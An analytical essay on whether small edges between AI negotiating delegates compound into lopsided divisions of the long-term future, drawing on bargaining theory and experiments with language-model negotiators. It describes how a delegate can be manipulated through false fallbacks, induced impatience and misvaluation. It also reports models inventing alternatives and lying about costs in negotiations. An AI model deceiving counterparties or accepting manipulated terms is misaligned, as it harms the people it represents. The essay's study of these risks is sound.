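# Whether Small Bargaining Advantages Compound into Lopsided Shares of the Long-Term Future

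## The question and the bargaining terms it depends on

Several writers on the far future expect groups with different moral views to divide the resources beyond Earth by agreement, with AI agents doing much of the negotiating. Nobody knows how well matched those agents will be. If one group's agent is a little better at resisting tricks and pressure, the group's advantage might stay small, or it might grow until the group controls nearly everything.

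Suppose two groups have equal claims to the affectable universe, the part of space that a civilisation starting from Earth could still influence. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, according to *No Easy Eutopia* from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The agents bargaining for the two groups are alike except that one is slightly harder to manipulate, and its side gets 51% of a typical deal.

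One deal leaves the shares at 51 and 49, but the shares after a hundred deals depend on what carries over from each deal to the next. If every deal concerns new resources and both sides start level each time, the better-represented group still holds 51 percent of the total. If each deal multiplies the ratio between the two holdings by 51/49, that group ends up with about 98 percent. A founding settlement, a single agreement that fixes shares (or the rules for dividing them) for a very long time, raises a different problem. If the parties cannot reopen it, the weaker agent's concessions remain in force.

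### Who bargains, and over what

A *value community* is a group that shares a view of what the future should contain and bargains as one party. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in those ecosystems even if most wild habitats are lost. A *delegate* is an AI agent that negotiates for a value community. For example, the welfarists' delegate might negotiate over which habitats to keep.

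Tomasik's two communities have even chances in a race to build the first artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do more or less anything a person can. The winner imposes its values on everything within reach. If victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, each side expects 50 from the race. That 50 is its *fallback*, what it gets without a deal (bargaining theory calls this the disagreement point). The welfarists could instead agree to remove only 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would also keep some copies of everything, along with robot animals and simulated ones that feel nothing. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as winning. Each side would then have a sure 60 instead of an expected 50. The *surplus* is what a deal creates beyond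 the sum of the fallbacks, here 20 points.

A *share* is the fraction of the contested long-term resources that one party controls. A community with 5 billion of the 20 billion galaxies has a share of one quarter, regardless of how it uses them.

*Moral trade* is a deal in which parties with different values each give up what they care about less for what they care about more. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Paul and Victoria. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor and does not think animals matter morally. Victoria is a vegetarian who gives about $100 a year to poverty charities. Paul stops eating meat, in exchange Victoria starts giving 1 percent of her income, and each thinks the world is better for it.

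*Manipulation* means using deception, pressure or adversarial input (text or data built to make an AI system misbehave) to get a delegate to accept terms that its community would reject if fully informed. An *edge* is the difference in deal terms that arises because one delegate is harder to manipulate than the other.

Tomasik's appendix illustrates how much a bargaining advantage can affect a deal. He changes the odds of the race to 80–20 in the ecologists' favour and writes the best available deals as a curve, E = 100 − A²/100, where A is the welfarists' score and E the ecologists'. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule, picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks, (A − 20)(E − 80). That deal gives the welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89 (Tomasik reads 34 and 88 off a table of trial values). With even odds, the same curve gives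 them about 61 and 63, so the welfarists' worse fallback nearly halves their score.

The Nash rule is a prediction about reasonable bargainers, but real ones don't have to follow it. With the odds at 80–20, any deal on the curve that gives the welfarists between 20 and about 45 leaves neither side worse off than fighting would. Tomasik points out that each of these deals is an equilibrium, because once one side insists on it, the other can only accept or lose the surplus. A delegate's skill determines where in that range the deal falls.

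### Why anyone expects such bargaining

Tomasik, who wants to reduce suffering and expects to be in a minority, argues that when two sets of values are not completely opposed, a settlement can give both sides more than they could expect from a fight. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement to war, on terms that roughly match each side's odds of winning. The terms therefore depend on each side's power. Tomasik accepts this and says that those who dislike it cannot avoid it. He also concedes that rivals often fail to reach a deal. Charities for and against gun control keep spending against each other when they could each redirect an equal sum to something both support. His reasons include that each side overrates its own effectiveness, and that the weaker side does not want to admit its weakness by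 redirecting more than a dollar for each dollar its rival redirects.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse start from the view that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value the future could hold, and they doubt that most people will come to agree on which futures those are. People agree today on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, maximising pleasure and maximising satisfied preferences lead to very different futures. More reflection may not bring agreement, since people who start with similar views can end up far apart if they reason in slightly different directions for long enough.

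So MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which only a minority, perhaps as small as one in a million when weighted by power, ends up caring about the right things. If everyone else mainly wants a pleasant civilisation on a human scale, the majority can have the Milky Way while the minority takes the other galaxies, and both get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some such mixture of partial agreement and trade is the most likely way to a mostly great future. After working through these arguments, MacAskill still puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at only 5 to 10 percent of what it might be, up from below 1 percent.

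AI matters to the argument because it would remove ordinary obstacles to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent delegates, AI systems far more capable than any person, to find deals nobody would otherwise notice, at almost no cost. They also expect "iron-clad contracts" to make mutual trust unnecessary.

Ord's account of trust suggests that contracts would solve only part of that problem. He distinguishes factual trust, that the other party will keep its side of the deal, from counterfactual trust, that it would not have done the same thing without a deal. Inspections and escrow can protect against broken promises, but contracts can't ensure counterfactual trust, because Victoria cannot check what Paul would have eaten if they had never spoken. When delegates bargain, what would happen without a deal is the fallback, so a delegate that convincingly misstates its fallback gets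 better terms.

*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) provides some evidence on whether people would accept deals of this kind. It reports two survey experiments, run with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, on deals in which opponents on party politics or abortion redirect their donations to a neutral cause. Large majorities were open to these deals. The main practical worry was credibility, especially among respondents with strong views, who were also less willing to deal. The paper is an early draft, and its respondents were thinking about donations, so it provides little evidence about deals over galaxies beyond showing that most people do not find the idea repugnant.

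Bargaining also invites extortion. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Alice, who does not care about animals, can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked into threats in depth. They worry that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries one out. How much Bob keeps would then depend largely on how well his delegate holds up under pressure.

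### What a lost share costs

How much a bargaining advantage matters depends on what the losing community wants. Some communities would value each additional galaxy as much as the last. Philosophers call such values linear in resources. Forethought calculates that, on a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

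Other wants can be met with limited resources. The forum essay *Stratified Utopia* gives the examples of weekend parties, raising children and the admiration of friends. Its author reports that the part of them that enjoys parties would not care if the universe turned out to be ten times larger or a tenth of the size. The table shows a linear community and one that wants only a single galaxy, and compares each outcome with an equal half.

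| Share left to the community | Galaxies | Value to a linear community | Value to a community that wants one galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 billion | 100% | 100% |
| 49% | 9.8 billion | 98% | 100% |
| 10% | 2 billion | 20% | 100% |
| 1% | 200 million | 2% | 100% |
| One galaxy | 1 | one ten-billionth | 100% |

A few values might be even more demanding. Tomasik describes an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so half the reachable matter gives a quarter of the value. Such an agent would rather gamble on winning everything than accept a guaranteed half. He thinks agents like this are rare.

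If most communities are easily satisfied, abundance may make the division less contentious. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay by Eric Drexler, argues similarly that the prospect of vastly greater resources weakens the incentive to fight over them, even when dividing them is zero-sum. That seems right for a community with modest wants, but a linear community loses the same proportion of its value from a given percentage cut in its share, however large the total.

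There are also reasons to think that linear values will be common among the communities competing for distant galaxies. A view can cap how good the universe as a whole can be and still be hard to satisfy. If the universe is as large as leading theories suggest, humanity can add only a tiny fraction to the total, and over so small a range any smooth value curve is nearly straight. Only a low cap on the difference that humanity itself makes has the effect shown in the table's last column. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people whose wants level off will prefer safe resources near Earth to distant ones that aliens may already occupy, and will trade most of the rest to people with linear preferences. The paper stresses that what anyone will want by then is very uncertain. If its argument is right, the contest for distant galaxies will be mostly between linear communities,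 which lose the most by their own values when their share shrinks.

Moral trade can reduce the loss when the two sides want different things. Tomasik's example is a race between a faction that needs planets for their iron and carbon and one that needs stars for their energy, where each can give the other what it would barely use itself. The Milky Way deal works the same way. *Stratified Utopia* assigns the 1 percent of the cosmos nearest Earth to human-scale values and the other 99 percent to linear values, and each side gets about 99 percent of what it wants. Under such a deal, the easily satisfied community can hold a tiny share and lose almost nothing.

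Trade does much less between two linear communities. Suppose one wants freedom, the other wants pleasure, and each owns a galaxy. They could build societies that are both free and blissful, but even if these were nearly perfect by both standards, each community would only about double its value, and in most cases the mixture will be far from perfect. Trade helps even less when the communities' values are similar. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both value worship but pray to different gods, so no single act of worship serves both.

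Trade of this sort does not undo a lopsided division either. Suppose a mixed galaxy is worth 60 percent of a pure one to each side, and there are 100 galaxies. If each community has 50, they convert all of them to mixed galaxies and both get 60. If the split is 90 to 10, each converts ten, which leaves the larger community with 92 and the smaller with 12. Both gain from the trade, but the smaller community gets 12 instead of the 60 it would get under an equal split, a loss of four fifths. Without trade it would get 10 instead of 50, which is the same proportional loss.

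Trade can offer larger gains when people share a goal. Forethought's researchers imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everyone cares about, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. Acting separately, they all make copies. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much to them, a thousandfold gain. A community that has lost ground would still benefit in full, because the shared good is worth the same to it whoever funds it. However, the gain grows with the number of owners who join, and a single owner of all million galaxies would just make copies. If small advantages do grow into near-total control, they also remove the conditions for the trade that would have compensated the losers best.

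### Two routes from a small edge to a large share

One way a small bargaining advantage could grow is through repeated deals. A community that does slightly better in one negotiation may enter the next with more resources, a stronger fallback option or a better delegate, in which case each gain would enlarge the next.

The other route is a founding settlement, and Tomasik gives a physical reason to expect one. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, is 110 million light-years across, so a congress at its centre would need 55 million years to assemble and another 55 million to send its decisions home. He concludes that the easiest time to divide the cosmos is before the first probes leave. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals are available only even earlier, while nobody knows how an intelligence explosion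 (a runaway speed-up in AI progress) will turn out. In a founding settlement, a bargaining advantage does not need to compound, because nobody can later change the terms it helped set.

Four forces could correct a lopsided result. The losing side can copy what the winner does, and AI safety writers call the claim that it generally can the "strategy-stealing assumption". Others can refuse to deal with a party that has a reputation for manipulation. The remaining parties can form a coalition against the leader, and all the parties can renegotiate the settlement later.

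## How manipulating a negotiator changes the terms of one deal

A bargaining advantage can compound over many deals only if it changes the terms of individual deals. Suppose two value communities are dividing 100 units of resources. If the talks fail, they fight, the fight destroys 20 units, and each side expects to end up with 40. Each side's fallback is therefore 40, and the surplus from a deal is the 20 units that fighting would destroy.

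A manipulator can influence how hard the other delegate bargains, what it believes its fallback is, and what it believes the traded goods are worth. The possible losses differ greatly among the three.

### Bargaining weight

Bargaining theory began with John Nash's 1950 solution, which assumed that the two bargainers were "equal in bargaining skill". Before Nash, economists mostly agreed that the outcome depended on a vague "bargaining ability" that their models left out, according to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989).

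Later theorists let the bargainers differ by giving each a weight, with the two weights adding up to 1. The weighted Nash solution raises each side's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying the two gains. When the parties are dividing a fixed total, the maximum falls where the two gains have the same ratio as the weights, so each side gets

outcome = fallback + weight × surplus.

With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the stronger side gets 40 + 0.55 × 20 = 51 and the weaker gets 40 + 0.45 × 20 = 49. A ten-point gap in weight leads to a two-point gap in the outcome because the weights divide only the surplus of 20. The same weights produce a larger gap when the parties have more to gain from a deal.

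| Each side's fallback | Surplus | Split with weights 55 to 45 | Split if one side takes the whole surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55 to 45 | 100 to 0 |
| 25 | 50 | 52.5 to 47.5 | 75 to 25 |
| 40 | 20 | 51 to 49 | 60 to 40 |
| 49 | 2 | 50.1 to 49.9 | 51 to 49 |

The last column shows the limit of what changing a delegate's weight can do. Nash's solution considers only deals that leave each side at or above its fallback, so even a delegate with a weight of zero secures 40.

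AI negotiators do sometimes give up a whole surplus. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), language models bargained over a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000. When copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, the median price was $225,000, which gave the buyer all of the $10,000 surplus. Because both sides used the same model, this result reflects a weakness in how it played the seller and isn't evidence about one delegate's advantage over another. It does illustrate the limit on such losses, since the typical seller lost the whole surplus and no more.

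### Where the weight comes from

The weighted solution does not explain why one side has more weight. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) derived an answer from how much each side loses from delay. In his model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. The side that receives a proposal can accept it or make a counter-proposal one round later. Each side has a discount factor, d, which is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after a delay of one round. A side with d = 0.99 loses 1 percent of the remaining value with each round of delay.

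Say side 1 goes first and keeps a fraction x of the surplus. If side 2 refuses, it gets to propose in the next round. It then has to offer side 1 only what side 1 could get by waiting one more round, which is d1 × x, and it keeps 1 − d1 × x. From where side 2 stands now, that is worth d2 × (1 − d1 × x), so this is the least that side 1 can offer without being refused. Setting 1 − x equal to it and solving gives the first proposer's share:

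x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 d2).

Rubinstein proved that no other outcome is possible if neither side believes threats that the other would not carry out. The sides agree in the first round, but how much each would lose by waiting still determines what each gets.

| Side 1's discount factor | Side 2's discount factor | Side 1's part of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 67.1% |
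| 0.99 | 0.95 | 84.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 91.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 66.7% |

Two discount factors that differ by 0.01 produce a split of about two to one. In the last row the gap is ten times smaller and the split is almost the same, because the split depends on the ratio of the two rates of loss. In the second and fifth rows, side 2 loses value twice as fast as side 1 and gets about half as much. Binmore and colleagues give the general rule for very short rounds: each side's share is the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates. Going first hardly matters at this level of patience. If the side with the 0.98 discount factor opens, the more patient side still gets 66.4 percent.

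These percentages apply to the surplus, so they work like weights of 67 and 33. In the 100-unit example they give 53.4 to 46.6.

Rubinstein's other case, in which each side pays a fixed sum for every round of talks instead of losing a percentage, is more extreme. If the first proposer's cost is even slightly lower than the other side's, the proposer takes the entire surplus. If it is even slightly higher, the proposer gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost for one round.

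An AI delegate's patience depends partly on its instructions and beliefs. A rival could persuade it that a deadline is close or that its community badly needs to settle. In the bargaining experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), the patience written into the agents' prompts accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in who got the surplus. A community that is willing to wait may still get an impatient side's terms because its delegate wrongly believes it must settle soon.

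The rules of the talks can matter even more than patience. *Modeling Bargaining*, lecture notes by Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), shows that one side gets everything if it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, or if it makes the last offer in talks with a fixed number of rounds. A side also gets everything if only it makes offers and both sides lose something from delay, even if it is the less patient one. A delegate could therefore lose the whole surplus by letting the other side draft all the proposals, which might look like a harmless point of procedure.

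A bluff about commitment has a similar effect. If a delegate convinces its opponent that it cannot accept less than 59 of the 100 units, it will get 59, because the opponent prefers 41 to the 40 it would get without a deal. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Binmore and colleagues doubt that bargainers can often bind themselves like this, but they consider binding offers overwhelmingly important where they are possible. The "iron-clad contracts" that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from superintelligent delegates might make real commitments common and false claims of commitment more believable.

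These models assume perfectly rational bargainers, and people do not behave that way. Osborne and Rubinstein note that responders often reject offers that insult them, so experiments with take-it-or-leave-it offers tend to end between an even split and two thirds to one third. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave its subjects unequal discount factors, found that learning, fairness and rationality all shaped the results, and that subjects tended to refuse inequitable offers. This tendency protects an impatient party. Whether AI delegates will have it, and keep it under pressure, depends on how their developers train them.

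### A false fallback

The weights are equal again, but one delegate has come to believe that its fallback is 30 when it is really 40. The manipulator knows this but bargains as if the fallback were 30. The surplus appears to be 100 − 40 − 30 = 30, and an even split gives each side 15. The manipulator gets 40 + 15 = 55 and the deceived side gets 30 + 15 = 45.

| Believed fallback | Supposed surplus | Deceived side gets | Manipulator gets | Deceived side's result against its true fallback |
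|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (true) | 20 | 50 | 50 | +10 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 55 | +5 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 35 | 65 | −5 |
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 70 | −10 |

The deceived side gets 30 plus half of what it believes its fallback is worth, so it loses half a unit for every unit by which it underestimates that fallback. If it believes its fallback is worth 20, it gets 40, the same as it would have had with no deal. If it believes its fallback is worth less than 20, it accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal.

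If the deceived community's share is above this threshold of 20, it still gains from the deal, though less than it should. Below 20, it would have done better to send no delegate, and the manipulator gets more than 60, which no advantage in bargaining weight could bring it. A weak bargainer can normally protect itself by walking away, but here the delegate underestimates what the community would get without a deal, so a bad offer looks like a gain. A community that suspects its delegate is this easy to fool has a reason to refuse talks, even when an honest deal would benefit everyone.

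If a delegate has other disadvantages, a smaller deception is enough to remove its gain from the deal. For example, if the deceived delegate is also less patient than its counterpart and gets only a third of the supposed surplus, convincing it that its fallback is worth 30 leaves it with no more than its true fallback.

The threshold is also higher when the fallback is a side's odds in a contest, as in Tomasik's race to build the first artificial general intelligence. Lower odds for one side mean higher odds for the other, so a single lie changes both numbers. In the 100-unit example, a delegate that believes the fallbacks are 30 and 50 sees the correct surplus of 20, adds half of it to its 30 and ends up with 40. On the curve that Tomasik uses for his ecologists and welfarists, if the odds are really even but the welfarists' delegate believes they are 80–20 against it, it signs for a score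 of about 33, when its community could expect 50 from the race. Believing that the welfarists had a 37.5 percent chance of winning would be enough to wipe out their gain from the deal.

Nobody can look up such odds. Tomasik thinks that the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow a great deal, and he would not settle early for little in return. A delegate that judged the movement by its present size would accept too little. A delegate could also overestimate the movement's prospects and refuse a good offer. Tomasik compares this to Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that on the stock market by 2012. An estimate that reasonable people can get wrong in either direction is a good target for a manipulator, because a false figure can look plausible.

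A manipulator can also lie about its own fallback. If it convinces the other delegate that it would get 50 without a deal, the supposed surplus is 10 and the split is again 55 to 45. But a claimed fallback of 60 leaves no surplus to share, and if the manipulator claims more than 60, the other delegate, which still knows its own true fallback, walks away.

Language models already tell this kind of lie. In the house sales that Shah and colleagues ran, OpenAI's o4-mini invented an alternative it did not have in 7 percent of negotiations, compared with 3 percent for humans. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) contains a transcript in which a seller rejects a profitable price, claiming that it is below its cost. The buyer later repeats the false claim when it explains its own reasoning. This shows that a delegate can come to reason from a counterparty's false claim, though one conversation does not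 show how often that happens.

Threats also work through the fallback. In a later model of Nash's, each side first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and those threats set the fallbacks for the talks. Binmore and colleagues stress that this works only if the threats are binding. A delegate that believes an empty threat is working from a false fallback, so the table above applies. If Alice bluffs that she will cut Bob's fallback from 40 to 20 and Bob's delegate believes her, Bob gets 40 and gains nothing from the deal.

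All of this arithmetic assumes that the parties get their fallbacks if the talks collapse for some reason outside their control. Binmore and colleagues found that when a party can take its fallback at any moment, the two sides divide the whole 100 as if the fallbacks did not exist, unless that would leave one of them with less than its fallback is worth. That party then gets exactly the value of its fallback, and the other side takes the rest.

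Suppose two equally patient sides are dividing 100, and each could get 40 by walking away. Each side gets 50. Persuading one delegate that walking away is worth only 30 changes nothing, because 50 is better than either figure. If the delegate is instead made less patient, with a discount factor of 0.98 against the other side's 0.99, bargaining alone would give it about 33, but it gets 40 as long as it knows that walking away is worth 40. If it is made less patient and also believes that walking away is worth only 30, it accepts about 33. The two manipulations together therefore leave it with less than it could get by walking away, which neither could do alone.

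Which version applies depends on how the contest would start. A community has an exit if it can start the contest whenever it likes. If it fears instead that the contest will break out by accident, the earlier case applies. Patience then matters less, because the weights move towards equality as the risk of a breakdown comes to outweigh the harm from delay.

### Misjudging what is traded away

In every example so far, the parties divided 100 units that both valued equally. In real deals, and especially in moral trades, the parties exchange different things, so each delegate has to know what those things are worth to its own community.

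Suppose a community holds rights to a group of distant galaxies that are worth 30 units to it. A rival community's delegate argues that aliens have probably settled most of them already, and the first community's delegate lowers its estimate to 10. The rival then offers resources near Earth that are worth 15 to each side. The first community's delegate expects a gain of 5 and signs, but its community loses 15. If the rights are worth 20 to the rival, the rival gains 5, and the two communities together lose 10.

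That last result could not happen in the earlier examples, where one side gained what the other lost and any deal saved the 20 units that a fight would destroy. A mistake about value can move goods to the side that values them less.

A manipulator may not even need to lie to a language model that negotiates on someone's behalf, because an extreme opening offer may have the same effect as a false claim. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models bargain over several attributes at once, each with its own value to each side. When the models had information about the other side's preferences, they worked out early and accurately what it wanted, but they did not reliably use this to win more of what mattered most to themselves. Opening offers shaped the final agreements far more than the models' actual values did. Requiring the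 models to spell out what they wanted in return for each concession made single turns look more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

A mistake about value is also the hardest to detect. Someone who overpays for a used car usually finds out within months. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses another language model to judge how honest and how credulous AI bargainers are, which is possible because the judge always has complete information about the deal. Nobody will have complete information about a galaxy that probes will not reach for millions of years. It has no market price, and its worth depends on what the community will come to value and on open questions, such as whether aliens are there and what technology will be able to do with it. When it judges the deal, the community may have to rely on the same arguments that misled its delegate.

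### How large the loss can be

A side can lose no more than the surplus through bargaining weight, whether the cause is impatience, a bad procedure or a bluff about commitment. The same limit applies if it believes a rival's exaggerated account of the rival's fallback. In the 100-unit example, none of these can leave a community with less than 40.

A delegate with a false view of its own side's fallback can lose more than the surplus. If it believes the fallback is zero and has no bargaining weight, it will sign away all 40 units. The community can limit the loss to the surplus by working out its fallback independently before the talks and forbidding the delegate to accept less. Liang and Xu recommend a check of this kind, automated profit verification, for weaker models, which accepted loss-making contracts in about a fifth of negotiations in their tests.

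A minimum of that kind does not help when the delegate misjudges what the goods are worth. In the galaxy example, a rule against accepting a loss would not have blocked the deal, because the delegate calculated a gain of 5. The loss is limited only by how much the delegate has authority to trade away.

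## Measured gaps between AI negotiators

In theory, a small difference in patience, or in what a delegate believes, can shift a large part of the surplus. Experimenters have begun to measure how much results differ between real AI negotiators. Most of them have tested general negotiating skill against opponents that were not trying to cheat. A skilled delegate can still be easy to trick, so resistance to manipulation needs separate evidence.

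In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) sort the advantages one party can have in AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether a party can get and use a capable agent at all. Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and behavioural tendencies, such as aggressiveness. Quantity can partly make up for lower quality, since several limited agents may outperform a single more advanced one, though the benefit shrinks if they are all alike. The experiments below give each party one agent and vary only its quality or its instructions.

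### An office market

The most lifelike test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee's answers became the instructions for a personal agent. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack, and nobody could step in or veto a sale.

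The market ran in four parallel copies. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus copies was the real one. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. Participants filled in a survey before learning which copy was real and how the copies differed.

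Because the same people offered the same items in every copy of the market, Anthropic could compare the prices that different agents got for each item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the average $20.05, so each effect is about an eighth of the average price. Swapping the models between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer lowers the estimated price by $5.13, about a quarter of the average. The gap was much larger for a few items. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times. In the mixed markets, Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

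These estimates cover only completed deals, which the agents chose themselves. If Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the figures overstate what they gained by haggling. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the like-for-like estimate of $2.45, presumably because the two groups of deals involved different goods. Prices alone also don't show how much of the surplus moved from one side to the other, which depends on the lowest price each seller would have accepted and the highest each buyer would have paid.

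Participants whose agents did worse gave little sign of noticing. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages can hide unfair deals, because a price unfair to the seller and one unfair to the buyer cancel out.

The survey also asked participants to rank what their agents had bought and sold in each copy. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345). But with only 28 people, the true preference for Opus could be anywhere from about 40 to nearly 80 percent, so the ranking doesn't prove that people can't see the difference. It does suggest that the difference is hard to see, since these participants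 could compare all four results and someone with a single agent would have only one.

The pilot has other limits. The participants were volunteers from one company who traded with colleagues using money the company had given them. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The pilot compared one developer's best model with its smallest, probably a much wider gap than two well-funded communities would face.

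### Gaps between strong models

Liang and Xu tested models that are closer to each other. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models, three capability tiers each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller's cost is $30 a unit, the buyer can resell at $60, and they bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. If they have not agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing, so the whole profit is surplus.

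In the core runs, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations, and their contracts captured 95.4 percent of the available profit. But they took about three rounds, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25 on average. Under the rules in the prompts, each round of delay reduced a party's remaining payoff by 10 to 60 percent. The abstract estimates that delay wasted 21 to 34 percent of the surplus, while the detailed results give 25 to 39 percent. Both estimates depend on the discount rates Liang and Xu chose. AI agents exchange offers in seconds, so a few extra rounds would waste almost none of the value in a bargain over the far future.

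Better models captured more of the total available profit, with the top tier getting 98.9 percent and the bottom tier 91 percent. Capability rank was a weaker predictor of how the profit was split. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers took 40 percent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models.

Head-to-head matches are more useful for measuring an edge, provided each model plays both buyer and seller, because the two roles do not have equal chances. The shares below come from Liang and Xu's figures, and the last column averages the two roles.

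| Stronger side | Weaker side | Its share when buying | Its share when selling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | 79% | 39% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 66% | 41% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52% | 65% | 59% |

In the first three rows, both sides are flagship models. The gap between Google's flagship and Alibaba's is as large as the gap between OpenAI's flagship and mid-tier models. Liang and Xu conclude that the provider predicts who gains more reliably than capability rank does. They don't know why providers differ, and three providers are too few to say how large such gaps usually are.

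These shares divide only the surplus, so in the earlier 100-unit example a 59–41 division would leave the two communities with 51.8 and 48.2.

One weakness of self-play and head-to-head matches is that the opponent is itself an unpredictable model. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces that opponent with a simulator. Its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, puts each of 13 models through the same 1,800 price negotiations with a simulated buyer or seller whose limit price, urgency and stance are hidden from the model. All the models except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, closed more than nine in ten possible deals and captured between 52 and 69 percent of the surplus. GPT-4o-mini captured 19 percent, less than a crude rule that concedes 1 percent of the remaining distance at each step.

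Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 69 percent, ahead of its successor Opus 4.7 with 66. Gemma 4 31B, which Google lets anyone download, captured 64 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 61. The ranking did not follow the order of release, so a community that buys the newest model would not always get the best negotiator.

Part of the gap comes from how well models use information. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 the opponent's limit price, urgency and stance, its share of the surplus rose from 56 to 97 percent. GPT-4o-mini stayed at about 18 percent when given the same information.

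### Patience and leverage

Rubinstein's result, that small differences in patience can divide a surplus very unevenly, holds only weakly for language models. In the supply-chain runs with a patient buyer and an impatient seller, the buyer's equilibrium share of the surplus is about 91 percent, but the models gave the buyer 71 percent. With the patience reversed, the buyer's equilibrium share is 13 percent, but the models gave the buyer 40 percent. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium predicts.

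Patience was still the strongest influence that Liang and Xu varied in the core runs. It made up 90 percent of the variation their analysis explains, but the analysis explains only about 15 percent of all the variation in buyers' shares between deals. Patience therefore accounts for about 14 percent of the total.

A principal can also write a discount factor into the prompt that differs from its true one. For sellers whose true factor was 0.9, stating that factor was best on average with every model. Five of the nine buyer models, however, earned more when the prompt made them less patient than their principals were. GPT-5-mini, for example, did better with a factor of 0.7. Bargaining theory would suggest the reverse, so a community cannot work out the best instructions for its delegate from theory alone.

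In the office market, by contrast, employees who asked their agents to bargain hard did not sell more, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for those asking prices, the effect shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. The two findings are compatible because an instruction to haggle hard mostly changes an agent's manner, whereas Liang and Xu changed the payoff the agent was trying to maximise and told its opponent about the change.

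Models can also fail to use a strong position. Shah and colleagues wrote six versions of their house sale in which the buyer, the seller or both had good or bad alternatives and little or much time pressure. They tested four small OpenAI models, each bargaining with itself, and the prices mostly did not depend on who had the advantage. GPT-4.1-nano, given details of the house, settled at the buyer's maximum of $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. GPT-4.1-mini, without those details, settled at the seller's minimum of $225,000 in all six versions.

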